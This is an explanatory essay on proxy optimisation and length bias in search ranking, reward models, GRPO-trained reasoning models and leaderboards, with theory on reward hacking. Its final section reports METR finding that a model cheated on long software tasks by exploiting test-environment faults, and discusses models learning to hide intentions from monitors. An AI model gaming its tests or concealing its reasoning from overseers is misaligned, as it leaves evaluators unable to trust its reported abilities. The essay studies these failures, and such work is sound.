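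The most useful tests change length and quality separately. Besides the padded answers, Soumik gave the judges 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was cut off. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time, including the two that showed no preference for padding. A judge can therefore prefer complete answers without favouring length in general. Li and colleagues hope to run randomised trials on human voters, which could establish how much of the Arena's length effect is bias. Until then, showing both the corrected and uncorrected rankings lets readers see which models rank higher because of long answers, though not whether the extra length was worth reading.

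## Longer reasoning in models trained on checkable answers

When a mathematics problem has a known solution, a program can check a model's final answer, so no rater is needed. Developers rely on this to train reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The model typically gets 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody scores the working, so a long solution can't earn points by looking thorough. If length inflation came only from people's opinions, it should disappear under this kind of training.

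DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from rewards for accuracy and format alone. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that its answers became both longer and more accurate during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with its starting model on 500 mathematics problems. The average correct answer, including the working, had grown from 621 to 4,965 characters, and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. The paper argues that some of this growth came from the arithmetic of the training method, though many researchers saw it as a sign that the model was learning to check its work.

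### How GRPO handles right and wrong answers

The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works in four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 16.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
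4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. It averages this effect over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers.

Older methods train a second network to predict what score to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves computation.

The flaw is in the fourth step. If two answers out of four are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 1. Averaging over tokens divides that penalty by the answer's length, so training pushes a 100-token wrong answer down by 0.01 per token, but a 1,000-token one by only 0.001. The model writes one token at a time, so training does little to discourage each step of a long wrong answer. Among right answers, the same division favours the short ones.

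The reward doesn't depend on length, so a developer who checked only the reward would find nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source versions of PPO, an older training method, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every text has the same fixed length and the division is harmless. As with the length correction in BM25, a divisor that looks harmless can determine which long texts benefit.

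### Two corrections

Liu and his co-authors call their correction Dr. GRPO, for "done right". It replaces the division by length with division by a constant, such as the maximum length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. With 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half are right and 0.24 if one is, so dividing by it doubles the advantages in the first case and roughly quadruples them in the second.

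*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, still divides by the standard deviation, but it also divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which has the same effect as dividing every answer by the group's average length. The table shows the push per token for an invented group of four answers with an average length of 400 tokens. It uses a constant of 1,000 for Dr. GRPO and leaves out a factor common to all three methods.

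| Answer | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +0.0050 | +0.0025 | +0.0005 |
| Right, 300 tokens | +0.0033 | +0.0025 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0100 | −0.0025 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0010 | −0.0025 | −0.0005 |

Both corrections give every token in the group the same weight, so the long wrong answer as a whole now gets ten times the penalty of the short one. They weight tokens differently across groups, because DAPO's divisor grows when the answers to a question are long, while Dr. GRPO's stays fixed. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes updates noisier.

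Liu and his co-authors trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, both with and without their correction. In both runs, answers grew longer while the reward was rising. After the improvement slowed, answers kept growing without the correction, but the correction limited that growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the correction made wrong answers much shorter and left accuracy about the same.

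They also used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 43.3 per cent of AIME 2024, a 30-problem American competition, within 3,000 tokens per problem. A DeepSeek model of the same size, trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, solved 10.0 per cent within that limit and 33.3 per cent within 8,000 tokens. Across all five benchmarks, however, the DeepSeek model with 8,000 tokens scored slightly higher, at 54.7 per cent compared with 51.4 per cent.

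DAPO reports adding its techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose AIME 2024 score rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Weighting every token equally added one point, from 41 to 42. According to DAPO, the main benefits of this change were more stable training and healthier growth in length, since the longest answers had often contained gibberish and repetition.

Researchers disagree about how much of the growth comes from GRPO's division. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer output than training on right answers alone, which fits Liu's explanation. *R²PO* (2026) measured only a small change after 100 steps of GRPO. On 100 grade-school problems, the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average right answer stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects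 of right and wrong answers on length roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in GSPO, a successor.

The starting model may explain some of the disagreement. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that training with GRPO was unstable for one small Qwen model and made its wrong answers much longer than its right ones, but was stable for a DeepSeek model that already wrote long answers. Relative to their average length, the Qwen model's answers to the same question varied in length more than twice as much as the DeepSeek model's. This could matter because dividing by length can distort training only if the lengths differ.

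Removing the division doesn't make training neutral about length either. *Cliff* (2026) calculates that when every token of an answer gets the same advantage, training lengthens answers only if the right ones are already longer than the wrong ones. In the table's example the right answers are shorter, so the net effect is to shorten answers. But if longer working helps the model reach correct answers, even a corrected method will, and should, lengthen the working.

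### When longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning helps a great deal on hard problems and very little on easy ones. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimetres are in a metre, and 610 hard puzzles and competition problems. Some of the models can answer with or without a separate reasoning stage. Each arrow in the table goes from reasoning off to reasoning on.

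| Model | Accuracy, easy | Reasoning tokens, easy | Accuracy, hard | Total tokens, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% → 93.8% | 0 → 1,519 | 6.9% → 29.2% | 1,943 → 13,072 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% → 98.3% | 0 → 1,632 | 18.9% → 55.5% | 1,501 → 12,057 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% → 99.3% | 0 → 706 | 32.1% → 58.3% | 2,229 → 14,035 |

The researchers' selection of questions exaggerates the contrast between easy and hard ones. They kept an easy question only if a model without a reasoning stage got it right all eight times, which left little room for improvement. They kept a type of hard problem only if Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning beat the much larger Qwen3-235B without it by more than ten points. Even so, a gain of 37 points on hard problems is too large for the extra reasoning to be just padding.

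Even so, some of those 12,000 tokens were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's o3 scored 65.0 per cent on the hard problems with 6,273 tokens, about half as many as the large Qwen3 model used. Liu and colleagues also found that, for nearly half the questions, the answers in which R1-Zero reconsidered its work were no more accurate than its other answers to the same question.

Comparing long and short answers across different questions can be misleading, because hard questions lead to both long answers and mistakes. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models from 2025 on puzzles of increasing difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8 to 5.7 per cent, while average length across the models rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. These results do not show that the extra reasoning caused the failures, because the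 puzzles also became harder.

A researcher can avoid this by setting the length herself. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) did so with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Accuracy fell from 53.8 per cent at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 48.2 per cent at 12,000–16,000. The best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark and 7,500 for the hardest. *DyCon* (2026) found that telling models to stop reasoning early hurt accuracy much more on competition problems than on grade-school ones.

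Another approach is to compare many answers to the same question. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, did this with three Qwen3 models and sorted the questions by how often each model got them right. For questions with a success rate between 25 and 75 per cent, accuracy was highest when an answer was close to the average length of the correct ones, or slightly shorter. For easier and harder questions, length made little difference.

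That last result is partly true by construction, since length can't matter much on a question that a model almost always or almost never solves. It still counts against the common assumption that the hardest questions should get the most tokens. But an answer may also be long because the model made an early mistake and used thousands of tokens trying to recover, in which case cutting it short wouldn't have helped.

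Nohara and colleagues therefore trained several versions of each model that differed only in the method and strength of length control. The best version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 24.7 per cent of AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while a version without any length penalty solved 19.5 per cent with more than 12,000. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap is between one and two problems. On AIME 2025, the same model's accuracy rose with length throughout, from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent. They think even the longest versions' answers may have been too short for those harder problems.

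They also found that as responses got longer, the model's most common answer to a question was right more often, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. Average accuracy stopped rising because individual attempts differed from the most common answer more often. A developer who asks the model many times and takes the most common answer might therefore want longer reasoning than one who asks once.

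### Penalties and budgets

Long reasoning costs money and time, so many developers include length in the reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes one of the simplest rules, which resembles the length penalties on reward models:

reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

With γ = 0.00005, a right answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.9 and one of 10,000 tokens scores 0.5. Other methods set a length budget. DAPO subtracts nothing up to 16,384 tokens, then a penalty that rises steadily to a full point at 20,480. ThinkPrune, which *Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes, cuts answers off at a limit and lowers that limit in stages. An answer that hits the limit usually gets no reward because it has no conclusion to check. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, covers a method that states the budget in the prompt and rewards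 the model for keeping to it.

These methods save tokens. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reports savings of up to half on the training problems with no loss of accuracy compared with the starting model. Weaker penalties saved less and improved accuracy. Accuracy can suffer more on harder problems. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60.00 per cent on AIME 2025 with 6,595 tokens, while a version trained with a length penalty scored 51.25 per cent with 5,599. The penalised version used 15 per cent fewer tokens and scored nearly nine points lower, although the two figures come from different test set-ups.

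A reward that combines accuracy with brevity is a new proxy, and a model can raise it by reasoning more efficiently or by giving up sooner. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the fraction of the maximum length used. If a model solves a hard problem 90 per cent of the time by using 80 per cent of the maximum length, it earns 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 on average. An immediate guess that is right 15 per cent of the time earns about 0.15, so the reward favours guessing. Applying the length penalty only to right answers raises the average reward for the long attempt to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18, barely more than the guess earns.

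*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same difficulty in an industrial system that predicts search queries. A short output may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Rewarding an exact length doesn't solve this, because the model can reach that length by repeating itself.

He and colleagues trained models with the reward from the guessing example. Their 4-billion-parameter model's answers at first became shorter without losing accuracy. Later the average length began to rise again, mainly because wrong answers were getting longer. The researchers suspect that continued pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, so it produced incoherent text. When they rewarded length instead, answers became longer, but the later growth came with more repetition. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment"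 in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) also found that rewarding length made a small model's answers longer but no more accurate.

GRPO can make a length penalty harsher than its designer intended, because it compares each answer's reward with the group average. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after the penalty and a wrong one scores 0. The average is 0.5, so training makes the longest right answer less likely. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), the penalty changes a right answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17. The remedy is to let length affect only how right answers compare with one another, so that training still reinforces each of them to some degree.

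Leaving long answers out of training can backfire too. Nohara and his co-authors tried training on only the shortest 8 of every 16 answers, which other researchers had found to reduce length. Their models' answers became longer than with no length control. They suspect that this method discards the long wrong answers, so training no longer discourages them.

Some failures blamed on length penalties may come from the training method instead. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), a different group from the designers of Dr. GRPO, gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model no reward for answers over 4,000 tokens. At the start, all 16 of the model's answers earned nothing on nearly half the questions, mostly because they were too long. Later, easy questions that the model always got right made up almost 40 per cent of each batch. The model learned to give short answers, which settled at about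 2,000 tokens, half the limit, and with ordinary GRPO its accuracy kept falling.

They then skipped questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, calculated the standard deviation over the whole batch and let unlikely tokens gain probability faster. With the same simple limit, answers became over 70 per cent shorter than the original model's, with no loss of accuracy on AIME 2024. The earlier loss of accuracy from shortening answers was therefore avoidable, at least for this model and test.

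Other developers adjust the pressure on length for each question. One penalty that Nohara and his co-authors tested grows with the model's success rate on a question, so it mostly shortens answers to easy questions, but accuracy still peaked at a middle length in many of their tests. At each step, a method by He and colleagues compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of a group of the model's answers. It then rewards length or brevity, whichever went with higher accuracy, and ignores length if there is no difference.

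The method scored up to 4 percentage points higher than GRPO on a 2026 competition and used up to 37 per cent fewer tokens than the model did before training. These figures have different baselines, so they don't show how many tokens the method saves compared with GRPO. The training signal for a single question can also depend mostly on luck. If only one answer in a group of 16 is right, the half it happens to fall in determines whether training rewards longer or shorter answers to that question.

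## What the cases share, and what they say about specifying objectives

Ranking formulas, preference training and leaderboards all rely on a score because their goals are hard to measure directly. They differ in who pushes the score up and in whether anyone has shown that doing so made the results worse.

| Case | Goal | Proxy | Who or what optimises | Main mechanism | Did the goal fall? | Repair | Left open |
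|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking formulas | Relevant documents first | Word matches, adjusted for length | Engines, and publishers if they pad | Extremal | Rankings were worse at extreme lengths | Partial length correction | Can't tell wide coverage from wordiness |
| Web search | Pages that serve readers | Google's hidden ranking | Publishers | Adversarial | Not shown for length | Updates and rater guidelines | Advertising still pays for padding |
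| YouTube | Videos worth watching | Ten-minute rule for extra ad breaks | Channel owners | Adversarial | Unclear: ratings fell, perhaps because of the ads | Eight-minute rule | Same incentive just below eight minutes |
| Preference training | Helpful answers | Reward model's score | Training | Causal | Not shown for length alone | Penalties, balanced data, split scores | Lost information, new biases |
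| Gold-score experiment | Large reward model's score | Smaller reward models' scores | Sampling or training | Extremal | Yes | Larger proxies, more data, early stopping | The gold score also comes from a model |
| Leaderboards | Ranking models by usefulness | Votes or a model judge's choices | Developers | Adversarial | Only in deliberate tests, where useless answers won | Length and style control | Useful detail loses credit |
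| Reasoning models | Right answers without wasted working | Checked answers | Training | None fits well | Accuracy held, but wrong answers grew longer | Equal weight per token, length budgets | The right length varies by question |

The choice of main mechanism is a matter of judgement because the mechanisms often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out. For example, a developer who publishes the best of ten leaderboard scores benefits from luck as well as training for votes. Reasoning models fit none of the four mechanisms well, because their reward measured correctness accurately and the distortion came from the rule that turned rewards into changes to the model.

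Length inflation is much easier to demonstrate than harm, because researchers could count the extra words but rarely had an independent measure of what readers lost. The clearest evidence of harm comes from experiments where researchers could compute the goal, such as the gold score or the share of correct answers.

### Publishers and trained models

A publisher wants visitors and income whether or not a search engine scores her pages, so if Google stops rewarding one trick, she will probably look for another. A language model at the start of preference training has no comparable stake in long answers. Training makes them more likely because the reward model scores them highly. If the developer corrects the reward model and starts again from the original model, nobody will be trying to make the answers long again. The table therefore treats preference training as causal and not adversarial.

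The difference affects which fixes are practical. A developer can stop training, examine the answers and repeat the run with another reward, but Google can't reset the web and start again with another formula. Keeping the formula secret may slow publishers down, but secrecy makes no difference in training, where the score of every answer feeds directly into the next change to the model.

Leaderboards combine the two situations. The model has no stake in its rank, but its developer does, and the developer will adapt to a new scoring rule much as a publisher would.

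### What an objective leaves out

Scores that favour long pages are one example of a more general problem, in which an objective omits something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising such an objective does harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can get more of one attribute only by giving up some of another.

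They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above that minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in its objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

A score that favours length omits the reader's time. As an invented example, let c be the value of the material on a page and t the value of the time the reader has left after reading it. The reader cares about c + t. Neither value can be negative, and because both draw on her limited attention, c² + t² can't exceed 100.

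| Material (c) | Time left (t) | Total value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| 5 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.00 |

Suppose a publisher starts in the first row and the search engine scores pages only on c, so the score rises with every addition. Adding material helps the reader until c reaches 7.07. After that, each addition takes more of her time than it is worth, and once c passes 9.80 she is worse off than she was with the original page.

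Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same kind of limit in an example about a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the objective. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and variety take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard. Total value rises at first and then drops below its starting level, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

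The example about reader time depends on the model's assumptions:

- More of each attribute is always better, other things being equal.
- The attributes compete for the same resources. A link that lets readers jump straight to the recipe would weaken this assumption, because extra material would then cost them almost no time.
- The objective never changes.
- The optimiser pursues the objective to the limit, whereas a real publisher stops adding words when they cost more than they earn.

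Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger result that the loss can be as large as you like. This requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. A reader's time probably doesn't meet the second condition, because she can limit the loss by closing the page.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, criticises the stronger result on both counts. The result shows that optimisation would do harm if the omitted attributes could fall far enough, but in a given case they might not. It also does not cover measures of value with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely fail even when things can only get so bad.

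Neth proposes a simpler condition. Optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they started if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The first row of the table meets this condition, because a page that uses up all the reader's time is worth at most 10 and the original page is worth 11.80. But a bad page with c = 3 and t = 3 is worth only 6, so even unlimited pressure to add material would improve it. This fits the mixed evidence about length, since some thin pages get better when their authors write more. Neth's results are about where optimisation ends, so they don't show how soon the harm begins.

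A length penalty can cause the same problem in reverse. Lamparth and colleagues believe it discourages hedging. If so, it penalises the extra words without rewarding the caution they express.

### When a simpler reward is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that can never mislead. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average total under each reward, this means that for some policies π and π′,

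J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, which means improving a policy under one reward can never make it worse under the other.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If she rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, it may neglect the kitchen, but the proxy is safe because it never scores a worse result above a better one. If she rewards it only for the attic, a clean attic scores 1 and a clean bedroom and kitchen score 0, although she would prefer the two clean rooms. Roughly, leaving things out of the reward is safe only if together they matter no more than any one of the things she includes.

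A proxy can also fail by ignoring differences in importance. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to her, but the proxy gives 1 for each. The robot will prefer cleaning the attic and the bedroom (worth 2.5) to cleaning the kitchen (worth 3). If the kitchen were worth 2, the equal rewards would be safe.

These safe examples depend on a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. If a policy can also act at random, as language models usually do, there are almost no safe simplifications. Suppose the goal and the proxy both score the best possible answer 1 and the worst 0, but the goal scores a padded answer 0.4 and the proxy scores it 0.6. A policy that gives the best answer half the time and the worst the other half averages 0.5 on both. Switching from it to a policy that always pads raises the proxy score to 0.6 and lowers the goal score to 0.4. A mixture of this kind exists whenever the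 goal and the proxy score the padded answer differently.

Skalse and colleagues prove that over all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible, or only those that act almost without randomness. But if the designer limits the system to a finite list of policies, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the goal.

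Skalse and colleagues call this standard "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never reach the two policies that cause the problem. They also stress that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking, and that developers had usually managed to avoid hacking in practice. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before releasing it.

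*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a looser definition, which compares the trained policy with the starting policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. In the earlier invented example of best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaked at 147 samples and returned to its starting level at about 24 million. Sampling between those points over-optimises the proxy but does not count as reward hacking under this definition. A developer who wants the best available model should worry about passing the peak, but one who mainly wants to avoid harm might accept the looser definition.

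### What each repair assumes

Many of the fixes for length bias adjust for a known confounder, a feature that affects the score but isn't part of the goal. BM25's length correction and the Arena's style control both work this way. The designer assumes she has identified the misleading feature and can separate its effect from that of quality, which is difficult when better answers need more words. The adjustment also misses features she hasn't thought of, as the null model's high score on AlpacaEval showed.

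A designer can also combine several measures, assuming they fail in different cases. If one judge scores an answer highly because it sounds confident, another may not. But judges trained on similar data may share a bias, and Neth notes that even a set of proxies can miss something that nobody can measure.

Hiding a measure works only if the people optimising for it can't infer enough about it from the results. In the student competitions, writers who didn't know the ranking function still made their texts more like those that had won. A measure is safer if its results never reach the optimiser, as with the gold score. But a developer who trains fifty models and releases the one with the highest hidden score is also optimising that score, although much more weakly than training on it would.

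Limiting optimisation pressure makes sense if the starting point is acceptable and most of the benefit comes early, as it did in the gold-score experiment. The designer also needs to know when to stop. Neth considers a case where people can't measure the goal but can tell whether things are getting better or worse. They run the optimiser until things get worse, stop, and try to build a better proxy. He finds this plausible for public policy, although laws or institutions might keep a failing target in place. With an AI system, people must also still be able to switch it off.

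Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest limiting what the optimiser may affect. If it has to leave unchanged every attribute that the objective omits, a gain in a well-chosen objective is a real gain. A publisher under this rule could add material only if the page took no longer to read. The rule is hard to apply in general because a designer would have to protect many attributes without knowing what they all are.

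Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider revising the objective as the situation changes. At each stage, the designer estimates how much value a little more of the limited resource would add if spent on each attribute. In the reader example, spending it on material adds about five times as much value as spending it on time when c is 2, but only about half as much when c is 9. The designer should therefore reward material at first, then time once c passes 7.07. If the optimiser wastes nothing and doesn't move too far between revisions, each stage improves the total. By combining revision with the rule against side effects, they can guarantee that the process eventually reaches the best possible state.

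Neth objects that this method requires the designer to measure every attribute and how much it matters. Someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Speed is another difficulty. Google revises its ranking regularly, but in product-review searches, affiliate links tended to increase again before the next update.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) guarantees, under its assumptions, that when a designer revises a reward using feedback, the best policy for the revised reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. This guarantee meets the standard set by Laidlaw and colleagues, but not the stricter one set by Skalse and colleagues.

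A different approach is to treat the stated objective as evidence about the goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that designers choose a reward with particular situations in mind. Their system therefore infers which goals would have made that reward a sensible choice in those situations, and acts cautiously in new situations where those possible goals conflict.

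Suppose a designer rewards length after looking only at pages on which the longer texts were also more informative. Her choice would make sense whether she wanted length or information, so the system treats both as possible goals. The value of a long page with no information depends on which goal she had, so a cautious system will avoid choosing it.

The method assumes that the reward worked well in the situations the designer considered. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method also needs a set of possible true rewards and a judgement, made before seeing any evidence, of how likely each one is. If the raters already preferred padded answers when the developer collected their choices, the first assumption fails, and the system could infer that people want padding.

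### Searching against human judgement

All these repairs depend on human judgement at some point, because people choose the confounders, notice when things get worse and supply the feedback. As the opening section mentioned, Yudkowsky argues that a strong enough search for high ratings would defeat the raters.

He imagines a system that writes one sentence at a time and a person who rates each sentence from 1 to 100. To make the case as favourable as possible, he assumes that the system is optimised only to get a high rating for its next sentence and has no plan to seize control of the ratings. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones developed in competition with other people, who could search only so hard for persuasive falsehoods. The system is useful because it finds sentences that people rate more highly than anything a person would have written, so it must be searching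 harder than people do. If it searches hard enough, it will find sentences that get high ratings for reasons unrelated to whether they are true or useful, and nobody may be able to predict those reasons.

The argument seems sound about what happens eventually, but it leaves open how much searching is too much. Smaller reward models failed within the range that Gao and colleagues tested, though a reward model may be easier to exploit than a person's judgment. The earlier study of long explanations found that ordinary text can already mislead people to some extent.

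One reply is that debate can extend human judgement. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person decides which has the better case. Nobody can check a very long argument at once, but the systems might divide it into steps that a person can check separately, as in a mathematical proof. A long proof doesn't need harder steps than a short one, so debate could handle harder questions without making the judge's task more complicated. Supporters accept that debate would fail at some level of optimisation, but hope to get useful help with AI safety before then. It is unclear whether arguments about medicine or politics can be divided as neatly as proofs.

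Another reply is that developers don't need so much optimisation pressure. They could train a system to roughly human level, run many copies and divide a large task among them. The gold-score experiment gives this some support, since most of the improvement came well before the peak. Yudkowsky, however, has argued that imitating people accurately is harder than outperforming them. For example, building a Go program that beats a particular historical master is easier than building one whose games scholars can't distinguish from his. This is a good objection to plans that need an exact imitation of a trustworthy person, but a weaker one to plans that need only competent work and can tolerate some differences from how a person would do it.

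Yudkowsky's example assumes a system that wants high ratings. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that training with rewards need not produce such a system. Reward strengthens whatever processes in the model led to it. A robot that gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin may come to pursue tidiness and have no interest in pressing the reward button. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim.

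Turner later separated two behaviours that people call reward hacking. Current models often satisfy a task's wording in ways its author didn't intend, but he sees little evidence that they seek the reward signal for its own sake. By 2025 he thought reward-seeking was more likely than he had before, because language models learn what rewards are from text before reward-based training begins. Others disagree more fundamentally. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about the dispute, the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of training algorithms.

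Over-optimisation can occur even if Turner is right. Training searches for high-scoring behaviour and strengthens what it finds, so a model may write long answers out of habit, without any concern for its score. The same search could also find misleading arguments that persuade the raters. Turner's objection matters more for what happens after training. A model that writes long answers out of habit will probably keep doing so when nobody rewards it, whereas a model that wants high scores might look for new ways to get them.

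### A test of long software tasks

A case that doesn't involve text length shows how quickly a measure can become unreliable once a model finds ways to avoid the work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete in half of its attempts. The length of a task is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

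In June 2026, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better score. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
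|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three rules solves the problem. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks.

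The case supports part of the general claim. Passing a task was a usable proxy for being able to do it until a model often passed by other means. Nothing suggests that cheating made the model worse at software, so the case doesn't show that performance on the real goal fell. It also doesn't show why the model cheated. The model could have been seeking a high score, or training could have strengthened shortcuts that it then used on METR's tasks. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

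Counting detected cheating as failure is another correction for a known problem, and it works only as well as the detection does. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR supported OpenAI's decision not to train the model on the content of its written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

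The amount of detected cheating is itself a proxy for how much a model cheats. If developers train models to reduce detected cheating, the models may become more honest or may only become harder to catch. METR says that it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, and that outside testers can't tell which has happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems.
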